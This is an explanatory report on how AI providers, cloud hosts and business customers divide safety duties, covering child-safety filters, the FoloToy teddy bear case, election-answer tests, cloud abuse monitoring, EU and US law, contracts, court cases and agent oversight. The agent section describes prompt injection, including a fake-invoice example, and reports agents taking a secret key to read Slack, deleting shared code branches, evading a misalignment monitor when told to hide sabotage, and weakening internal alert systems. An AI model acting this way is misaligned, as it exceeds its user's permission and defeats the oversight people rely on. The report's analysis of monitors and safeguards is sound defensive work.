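- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviour
- dangerous activities and challenges
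- romantic or violent role-play
- age-restricted goods and services

Customers can use the policies to filter live conversations or review old ones. OpenAI took advice on the policies from outside groups, including Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses media and technology for families. OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they don't include all of its own internal rules. The announcement gives no error rates, so a company should test the policies on messages like those its users send.

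The easiest tool to use is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application sends with each request. The developer can use it to limit the model to the current lesson, and can add a few examples of good answers to help keep the model on topic. But a persistent user may get the model to ignore these instructions, so limits in the application's own software are more reliable. OpenAI suggests offering a menu instead of a text box, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, and returning a stored answer where one exists. Anthropic suggests restricting users to a limited set of prompts, or having Claude review only a particular collection of documents. All of these limits make the product less flexible.

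### A study application for children

Suppose a company is building a study application for pupils aged 10 to 15. A sensible set-up might look like this:

1. The company chooses a provider that allows products for minors. If it chooses OpenAI, it sets up zero data retention before any pupil under 13 logs in.
2. Pupils log in through their school, which already knows their ages. At the start of each session, the application tells them that they are talking to an AI that can make mistakes.
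3. The system prompt keeps the model to the current course, forbids it to act as a friend or romantic partner, and tells it to explain a problem rather than write an essay for the pupil to hand in.
4. The application sends the relevant textbook pages with each question, so the model has less need to rely on what it learned in training.
5. A classifier checks both the question and the answer against the company's own policy. The pupil sees the answer only after it passes.
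6. If a pupil mentions self-harm or abuse, the application shows a helpline and alerts a named adult at the school. For less serious problems, it steers the pupil back to the lesson.
7. Pupils and teachers can report a bad answer, and a member of staff reads each report.

The company couldn't have staff read everything that the classifier flags. If 50,000 pupils each sent ten messages a day and the classifier flagged 1% of those messages, staff would have 5,000 to read, which would take more than 80 hours a day at a minute each. The company therefore needs a separate, narrower rule for the few messages that require a person.

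Some features would bring further duties. If the application used Claude to decide whether a pupil had cheated, a qualified person would have to review the decision. OpenAI's rules would forbid using a webcam to judge whether pupils were bored. If pupils could message one another or upload photographs, the company would also have to guard against grooming and abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises teams of all sizes to plan for such misuse from the start, because safeguards are harder to add once a product is complex.

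Before launch, testers should try to lead the application off topic, including in long conversations. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the system prompt.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

In November 2025, the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, published tests of AI toys. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was made by the Singapore company FoloToy. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that the bear gave details of how to find and light matches. AFP reported that when testers mentioned "kink", the bear went into detail and asked about the user's sexual preferences. In other conversations, lasting up to an hour, it discussed more graphic sexual topics.

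The testers accepted that children are unlikely to raise kink with a teddy bear, but they were surprised that the toy kept introducing explicit ideas of its own, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). So a child who began with a much milder question might also have heard something unsuitable.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models because the company, which makes the AI teddy bear Kumma, had broken its policies. The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills* quotes OpenAI's rule against using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and began a safety audit. It later resumed sales and said it had added safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. AFP reported that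 Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

OpenAI announced the suspension only after PIRG had tested the toy. OpenAI might have been able to spot the problem earlier, because FoloToy's system prompt probably told GPT-4o to speak as a teddy bear. But much of what the bear said about sex would have been acceptable in a conversation between adults, so a classifier that didn't account for the audience could easily have missed it.

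Other problems would be hard for any content filter to catch. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys in PIRG's tests sometimes discouraged them from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A plea to keep playing contains no dangerous information for a filter to detect. The toy's maker is much better placed than the provider to notice this behavior, because it can test the toy over a whole play session.

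CNN reported that PIRG's RJ Cross called removing one product "far from a systemic fix". Futurism's *Model Behavior* describes a later test in which PIRG signed up as a developer with several providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number, but asked no substantive questions about the product. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models or whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

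### The October 2026 election test

A customer may also wrongly assume that the API includes every protection in the provider's own chatbot. This issue arose when researchers from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers the chatbots gave in October about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline.

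On these questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave voters in a Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones.

The researchers ran part of the test through an API. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore not have been active. The researchers replied that they had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those from the web interface and found them comparable. Outsiders would need to see that comparison and know which safeguards Anthropic meant to judge who was right.

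If Anthropic was right, a voter-information application built on Claude could lack protections that Anthropic gives its own users, and the developer might not realise it. If the researchers were right, Claude gave voters poor information both through the API and in Anthropic's own product. In either case, the developer would need to supply current dates from election officials. A harmful-content classifier wouldn't help much, because a wrong deadline looks just like a correct one.

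AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes an earlier test of five models through their APIs, in which election officials and AI researchers rated more than half the answers inaccurate. AP noted that voters don't use chatbots in exactly this way. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't train its model often enough to provide real-time information about particular elections, and that it planned to direct users to accurate voting information. The error rates from 2024 and 2026 aren't comparable, because the tests used different questions and methods.

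NPR also found that a customer can't rely on the model's first refusal. It asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all declined. When the testers said they were in a hurry and asked again, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates to match the user's politics. A company building a nonpartisan voter guide would need to check the model's answers itself to prevent this.

### Who should set the safeguards?

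*Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, an early 2024 report by the US think tank Center for American Progress, described the safety requirements for API customers as almost nonexistent. It urged providers to require content moderation and let users report problems.

That description is now out of date for the most severe harms, because providers screen API traffic for them and ordinary customers can't turn the screening off. It is more accurate for content that is unsuitable only for some audiences, because Google's adjustable filters are off by default and OpenAI's moderation service runs only when a developer calls it.

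There appears to be no public count of how many customers add their own safeguards. OpenAI and Google could publish a partial one, since they can see which accounts use the moderation service or turn on filters. That count would miss companies that run their own classifiers, but it would show whether most customers use the tools the providers offer.

The safeguards companies add may not work well. In tests of AI toys published in January 2026, Common Sense Media found that 27% of outputs were inappropriate for children despite the makers' protective measures. The rate in ordinary play is probably lower, because testers deliberately look for problems, but this is still a poor result for children's products.

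Central safeguards protect people who use products from companies with no safety staff, and they let a provider fix a weakness for every customer at once. But the same settings can't suit every product. Google gives the example of a developer writing video game dialogue, who may want to allow more content that Google's filter rates as dangerous. A filter strict enough for an AI teddy bear would also frustrate a crime novelist or a sexual-health charity.

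Providers could keep most of this flexibility and still protect more children by changing the defaults. They could ask every new developer whether children will use the product, as Anthropic did in PIRG's test, and turn on strict filters if so. A developer who wanted looser settings would have to explain why. Google's terms already allow it to review applications with less restrictive settings, but this is weak protection when the adjustable filters are off by default.

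Under this arrangement, a careless toy maker would start with filters it might never have thought to add. A dishonest one could still claim its product was for adults, but the provider could check that answer against the system prompt. If the prompt instructed the model to play a cuddly bear for five-year-olds, the provider would have good reason to investigate without waiting for a consumer group to do so.

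## Who is responsible when several companies stand between the model and the user?

In the teddy bear case, OpenAI could cut off the toy maker directly. Many business applications involve longer chains of companies, and the company that finds a problem may have no contract with the one that can fix it.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic lets patients book appointments through a chat assistant, which it rents from a scheduling company that serves 400 clinics. The scheduling company buys access to a model through a cloud company, which hosts it for the provider that developed it. The scheduling company is the API customer, and the patient is the end user. The clinic has no contract with the cloud company or the provider.

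| Company | Can it see the patient's messages? | Can it identify the patient? | Whom can it cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Yes, if the product shows them | Yes, from its records | The patient |
| Scheduling company | Yes | Usually, from a login or phone number | The patient or the clinic |
| Cloud company | During processing, and later if it keeps them | Only if the text names the patient | The scheduling company, and so all 400 clinics |
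| Provider | Depends on the cloud company | Only if it gets the text and the text names the patient | Depends on the cloud company |

Suppose someone repeatedly asks one clinic's assistant how to make a poison. If the model runs on Amazon Bedrock, AWS may email the address on the scheduling company's account to ask about the activity, and may suspend access if nobody replies. If the address belongs to an engineer who has left, 400 clinics could lose their booking assistant because of one user's requests. To prevent this, the scheduling company needs a mailbox that somebody reads and a log that links each request to a clinic and a patient.

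Other problems never reach the cloud company's staff. If a patient asks to move an appointment because their chest pain has got worse, that isn't misuse, so an abuse monitor isn't designed to flag it. The scheduling company and the clinic have to make sure a nurse sees the message.

### Who monitors requests on each cloud?

Amazon gives model developers the least access. According to AWS, each developer's models run on Bedrock in accounts that Amazon's staff operate and the developers can't enter. Bedrock customers used to have to share their Fable 5 and 5.1 data with Anthropic, but by October 2026 Amazon had replaced that requirement with a setting called `aws_review`, as AWS's *Data retention* explains. Amazon now keeps the 30 days of data itself, and its staff may review exchanges that a classifier flags.

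Anthropic still decides which Bedrock customers can have ZDR for these models. A company that can't allow human review can block the setting across its AWS accounts, but any model that requires review will then be unavailable.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself under one of two arrangements in Foundry, its service for hosted models, and OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts. If Microsoft's software finds signs of abuse, an AI model usually reviews a sample of the customer's prompts and answers first, and Microsoft employees may then review it too. Microsoft says that for models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there.

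Anthropic runs Claude in Microsoft Foundry, even when the model is on Microsoft's hardware. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that if the customer chooses Azure hosting, content flagged for Anthropic's review stays on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Classifier scores and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant who said a large Dutch bank had barred the use of Claude through Foundry because of Anthropic's role and the lack of a European processing zone.

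Google monitors most Gemini models itself. It may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, though customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's recent GPT models, Google logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer analyse these logs with automated tools.

The two companies' documentation conflicts on what data Anthropic receives. Google Cloud says customers must share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. A clinic would need a written answer before sending patients' messages through this route.

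| Model and cloud | Who looks for abuse | What reaches the developer | Can a customer avoid human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Amazon, by automated analysis of flagged traffic | No prompts or answers | Amazon describes only automated analysis; eligible customers can get ZDR |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | Amazon | No prompts or answers | Yes, with ZDR, if Anthropic approves |
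| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft | No prompts or answers | Yes, if Microsoft approves |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic processes all requests and reviews flagged content | ZDR is available, with Anthropic's exceptions |
| Claude Fable and recent GPT models on Google Cloud | Google and the developer | Documentation conflicts for Claude | Possibly, with ZDR, if the developer approves |
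| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google | Google is the developer | Yes, by default under a master agreement |

A customer therefore can't tell from the model's name who will see its data. If the scheduling company uses Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, Amazon doesn't retain the messages and Anthropic doesn't receive them. If the company uses the same model on Foundry, Anthropic processes the messages.

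Filters follow different rules from human review. Any Foundry customer can adjust the thresholds of Microsoft's filters, but turning them off requires approval. According to Microsoft, only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply for it. A small scheduling company would probably not qualify, even if the filters kept blocking patients' descriptions of their symptoms. AWS says such blocks can affect legitimate users, including healthcare providers processing notes from crisis interventions.

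Microsoft can also switch off human review for approved customers, who can check in their Azure settings that Microsoft has stopped storing data for abuse monitoring. Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate. If its software still finds signs of severe abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of suspension.

### Unofficial resellers

An unofficial reseller opens or steals accounts with a provider and sells access to them, often to people in countries the provider doesn't serve. The provider sees many strangers' requests under one name. The buyer has no contract with the provider and nobody to appeal to if the provider closes the account. The reseller can also read and copy every message, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. A low price wouldn't justify these risks for a clinic.

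### What the EU AI Act requires of each company

The AI Act regulates AI models and the systems that companies build with them. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the companies into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. In the clinic example, the scheduling company is the integrator and the clinic is the deployer. The Act calls the integrator the "provider" of the finished system, so "system provider" is a clearer name for that role.

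The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed some of its duties. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaking those duties; chatbots must tell people that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
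| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the amendment didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models.

Article 53 requires a model's provider to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, the usage policy, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate the model.

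The list doesn't include how often safeguards block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. A scheduling company could argue that a high rate of blocked medical questions is a limitation it needs to know about, but the Act doesn't expressly entitle it to that rate. Regulators could fix this by asking for error rates by subject, which would reveal little to an attacker.

Under Article 25, another company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*. The same applies if the company changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

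Booking appointments isn't normally high-risk, but the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If the clinic started using the assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first, the clinic could become the system's provider, even though it wrote none of the software. From December 2027 it would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight, among other duties.

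The company that first supplied the assistant must help the new system provider. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But the supplier owes none of it if it has clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A scheduling company could therefore avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms, and a clinic that overlooked the sentence would have no right to the help.

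A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendment added "AI model" to the supplies this rule covers, making clear that it applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The rule has no provision for cases where a small customer and a large model provider can't agree. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that real value chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act describes.

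According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the chatbot rule already applies to any organisation that has developed a chatbot under its own brand. These organisations must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and most will need their model's provider to supply the marking. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply.

Under the new bans, a company may not sell a system that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make the banned images without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These must reliably prevent such images and correct any misuse that comes to light. A company that builds an image editor on an API should test the provider's filters itself and act on complaints, because the bans also apply to the finished system.

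Different regulators may supervise a model and the product built on it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems built by the same company or group as the model. National authorities would normally supervise the booking assistant, since the scheduling company and the model provider are separate businesses. A national authority that traced a fault to the model would need the AI Office's help.

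### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives model providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act says may pose "systemic risk".

Providers that follow the chapter write a safety framework, assess risks before release, and choose safeguards strong enough to keep those risks acceptable. The risks they consider must include at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The chapter suggests safeguards such as filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users.

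It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents linked to a model. A provider should send a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, and within ten days of a death. To meet these deadlines, the provider may need information from the customer whose product was involved, so the contract should specify how quickly the customer must report an incident.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies. Only official technical standards can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

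### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new frontier model's risk assessments. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

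SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and doesn't require any particular classifier or monitoring system. But it makes a provider's published promises about safeguards more useful, because the state can penalise a large developer that breaks them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

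California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. It applies to the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if that company rents the model through an API. The company must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and must remind users it knows to be minors to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue.

The other law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company was at fault, so the law doesn't settle how the companies in a chain should share the blame.

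These laws may change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal them.

### How contracts move the cost

Companies pass the model provider's rules along the chain through their contracts. Amazon's terms require Bedrock customers to follow each model provider's usage policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy*, and providers can update these policies independently. The scheduling company therefore has to watch for changes by both Amazon and the model provider, and put matching rules in its contracts with clinics.

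Contracts pass much of the risk to the customer. AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their end users enter into Bedrock and for the content it generates. Microsoft says its controls don't replace each organisation's responsibility to choose suitable safeguards.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 show how a contract can divide liability between a model provider and its customers. OpenAI promised to cover certain intellectual property claims against customers. In return, customers promised to cover third parties' claims against OpenAI that related to their applications, their inputs or their breaches of its rules. With some exceptions, neither side's liability could exceed what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

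Suppose the scheduling company had paid $80,000 in that time, and a patient won $3 million from it after the assistant mishandled an emergency. Under terms like these, the company could normally recover no more than $80,000 from the provider, even if the model caused the error. If the patient also sued the provider, the company might have to pay the provider's legal costs. A large hospital group could negotiate better terms, but a start-up usually has to accept the standard ones or buy insurance.

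Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against some copyright claims, depends on the customer using certain filters and other measures. A company that gets approval to turn off filters should check whether it would lose this protection.

Contract clauses between the companies settle which of them pays, but they don't bind an injured patient who never agreed to them. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive bars companies from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person. It treats software as a product, so that person can claim against the maker of a defective application, and may also be able to claim against the maker of a defective component, such as the model.

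The patient still has to show that something was defective. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, but it can't disclose a conversation that nobody kept. A scheduling company that uses ZDR should therefore keep its own secure records, to investigate complaints and to defend itself.

### What have the courts decided?

The largest cases concern providers' own products. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Their complaints describe ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and helping with suicide or violence or failing to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work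 with the states. More than a dozen private lawsuits make similar claims.

These cases could establish what counts as a reasonable safeguard, which would also matter to companies that use the API. But OpenAI designs ChatGPT, markets it and deals with its users, so it can't blame another company's application. The cases therefore don't test who is responsible when an API customer builds the product.

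Smaller disputes suggest that the business dealing with the public can't easily shift the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The clinic would have the same difficulty blaming its assistant for giving a patient the wrong appointment time.

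A software supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied to other companies. A US federal court ruled in 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling shows that a company in the middle of the chain can face claims as well as its customers, though the court didn't decide whether the tools discriminated.

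*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to testing whether a company further up the chain could be held responsible. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She also sued Google, which she said had contributed to the technology. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including one that treated Google as the manufacturer of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

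The case also differed from an ordinary API sale. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google, and the mother alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app. Under a common rule in US product law, a component's supplier is liable if the component is defective or if the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating it into a defective product.

No US court appears to have given a final ruling on whether a provider is liable for harm caused by an independent customer's application. A patient hurt by the booking assistant would struggle to show that the provider helped design it, because a provider with millions of developers knows little about most of their products. The patient would have a better case against the provider if the problem lay in the model itself, for example if it often failed to follow a clear instruction to pass urgent symptoms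 to a nurse. If the scheduling company had never given that instruction, the company would be much more clearly at fault.

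## What changes when the application is an agent or a customised model?

If the clinic's booking assistant only writes text, it can tell a patient the wrong time but can't cancel anyone's appointment. Once the scheduling company lets the model change the calendar, the assistant becomes an agent, and its mistakes can take effect before anybody reads them.

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a structured instruction, such as one to delete a record, and the customer's software carries it out and returns the result. The provider sees both, but the deletion usually happens on a computer the provider doesn't control.

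Classifiers that look for harmful content are poorly suited to monitoring agents. A command to delete a table contains no dangerous knowledge, and whether it is right depends on which table the user meant. Agents also work for hours, so small error rates add up. If an agent did something unwanted in one step out of 10,000, a task with 500 steps would have about a 5% chance of going wrong.

Harm from agents is often unintended. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents took too much initiative. One deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

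To estimate how common serious cases are, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and simulated the results of the model's actions. It counted 34 cases of behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34 cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

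Astra's rate is about one task in 1,600. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about six such cases daily, though OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers'.

### Prompt injection

Agents also read text that their users didn't write. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page, email or file so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. For example, an attacker might send a fake invoice containing an instruction for an accounting agent to email the company's customer list to an outside address. The user is the victim here, so vetting users or closing their accounts wouldn't help.

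In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks. An attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's figure is more useful for a company whose agent browses the open web, because an attacker who can plant text on many pages gets many attempts.

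Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models when a classifier checked their actions. Without the classifier, 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves provided most of the protection. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19.03% of the attacks without an automatic reviewer and 5.83% with one. The test did not include the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI updated its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

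### How OpenAI monitors customers' agents

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it introduced misalignment monitoring for customers, to detect when a model acts against what its user intended. The monitor checks the agent's internal reasoning, its tool calls and the rest of the conversation for signs that the agent has misunderstood its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI applies it to Astra's tool use in ChatGPT, Codex (its coding agent) and the Responses API. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitoring uses significant computing power.

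A customer's protection depends on how its software sends requests, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains.

| How the application sends requests | Does OpenAI monitor them? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, it can only send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

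OpenAI can recognise that a new request continues an earlier conversation if the developer uses any of three features: persisted reasoning, which carries the model's earlier reasoning into the next request; a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open; or compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that it can continue. Without them, OpenAI can't connect the requests or block the next one. A developer who chose the simplest way to send requests may therefore have given up the automatic stop without realising it.

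To receive alerts, a customer sets up a webhook, a web address to which OpenAI sends automatic messages. Each message contains only an ID, which the customer's software uses to fetch the alert. The alert identifies the request and response involved but contains no transcript. It may also omit the category of concern, particularly for customers with zero data retention, so the customer again has to rely on its own records.

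If the alert's `request_paused` field is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may still be running and its earlier actions are not undone.

### An agent that deletes live records

Suppose a furniture shop asks its agent to tidy a customer database by removing duplicates. The database has a test copy and a live version with similar names, and the agent's password works for both. The agent treats customers who haven't ordered for two years as clutter and sends a command that deletes 40,000 live records.

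The shop's software runs the command in two seconds. OpenAI's monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so it may flag the command only after the records are gone. OpenAI can then block the agent's next request, but it can't restore the data.

The monitor would help more if the agent deleted 1,000 records at a time. If each batch took ten seconds and the monitor reacted after thirty, the shop would lose about 3,000 records and keep 37,000.

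When OpenAI blocks a request before the answer starts, the application receives an HTTP 403 error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The error can also arrive partway through a streamed answer. In either case, the application should stop sending actions for that conversation and must not retry automatically, as many programs do after an error. It should save the relevant records and show the error to the person responsible for the task, who can compare the agent's actions with what they asked for.

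In some OpenAI products, the user can read an explanation and let the agent continue, but a conversation stopped through the API can't resume. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* suggests that developers build a screen where someone can review the agent's actions. For the shop, that screen should list the deleted records and the latest backup.

A flag doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong. Even if the shop had asked the agent to delete inactive customers, the monitor might have stopped it halfway through, and an employee would have to work out which records remained.

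### How reliable is the monitor?

OpenAI's documentation warns of both missed problems and false alarms but gives no rate for either. The best available evidence comes from an earlier system that OpenAI used on its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that system examined tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It caught every case that employees had reported separately. That is a good sign, but employees can report only what they notice, so the system may have missed problems that were harder to notice.

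The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which has become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning. When researchers told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent kind of alert from OpenAI's monitoring system. A specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions, and was set by OpenAI to catch as much as possible, missed almost nothing.

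Those tests matter less for the furniture shop, because OpenAI's evaluations suggest that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. Subtle failures, such as deliberately poor work, are much harder to identify from actions alone. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks.

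### Checks the customer has to build

Because monitoring can come too late, the customer needs controls that work before an action takes effect. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to check every proposed tool call against what the agent is allowed to do, and to ask a person about ambiguous or high-risk changes. It also recommends independent limits on file and network access, audit logs, and software that blocks actions when the review system is unavailable. The same advice suits any agent that can do serious damage.

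Limited permissions would have helped the furniture shop most. It could have given the agent a database account that could read records and mark them for deletion but not delete them. The database would then have rejected the delete command, whether the agent had misunderstood its task or followed an attacker's instructions, without the shop having to detect the problem first.

The shop could also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live systems and little or no access to the internet. The agent would tidy a copy of the database, and an employee would compare the result with the original before changing the live database. This takes more time and storage, and the shop has to protect the copy too because it contains customers' personal data.

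Some of an agent's actions must eventually take effect in the real world, and a person should approve the consequential ones first. The approval request should describe the action in plain words, such as "The agent is about to delete 40,000 records from the live database." An employee shown only the raw command might not notice which database it names.

Finally, the shop should keep an audit log of each tool call, its result and who approved it, and store the log where the agent can't edit it. The log lets the shop find out what happened and repair the damage, though it doesn't prevent harm by itself.

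A company can also instruct its agent to ask before taking certain actions. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing tasks. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of unauthorised purchases fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of data leaks stayed about the same. Such instructions are easy to add and worth including, but they depend on the judgement of the same model the company is trying to check.

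### Do people catch dangerous actions?

Human approval works badly when people have to give it all day. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably safe, but an Anthropic experiment suggests many people stop reading them.

In one study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment where one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

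The gap is too large to be explained easily by Anthropic having a product to promote, or by testers perhaps being less careful than they would be with their own work. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the total from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

Human approval can still be useful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A company would probably get more careful decisions by asking an employee to approve one clear plan and a few irreversible steps than by asking about every command.

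Auto mode's measured error rates vary widely from test to test. The March figures below are Anthropic's own, as reported by gu-log (2026). BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside stress test.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Permitted actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls, March 2026 | Not measured | 0.4% |
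| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, March 2026 | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 invented data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| Outside stress test of 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |

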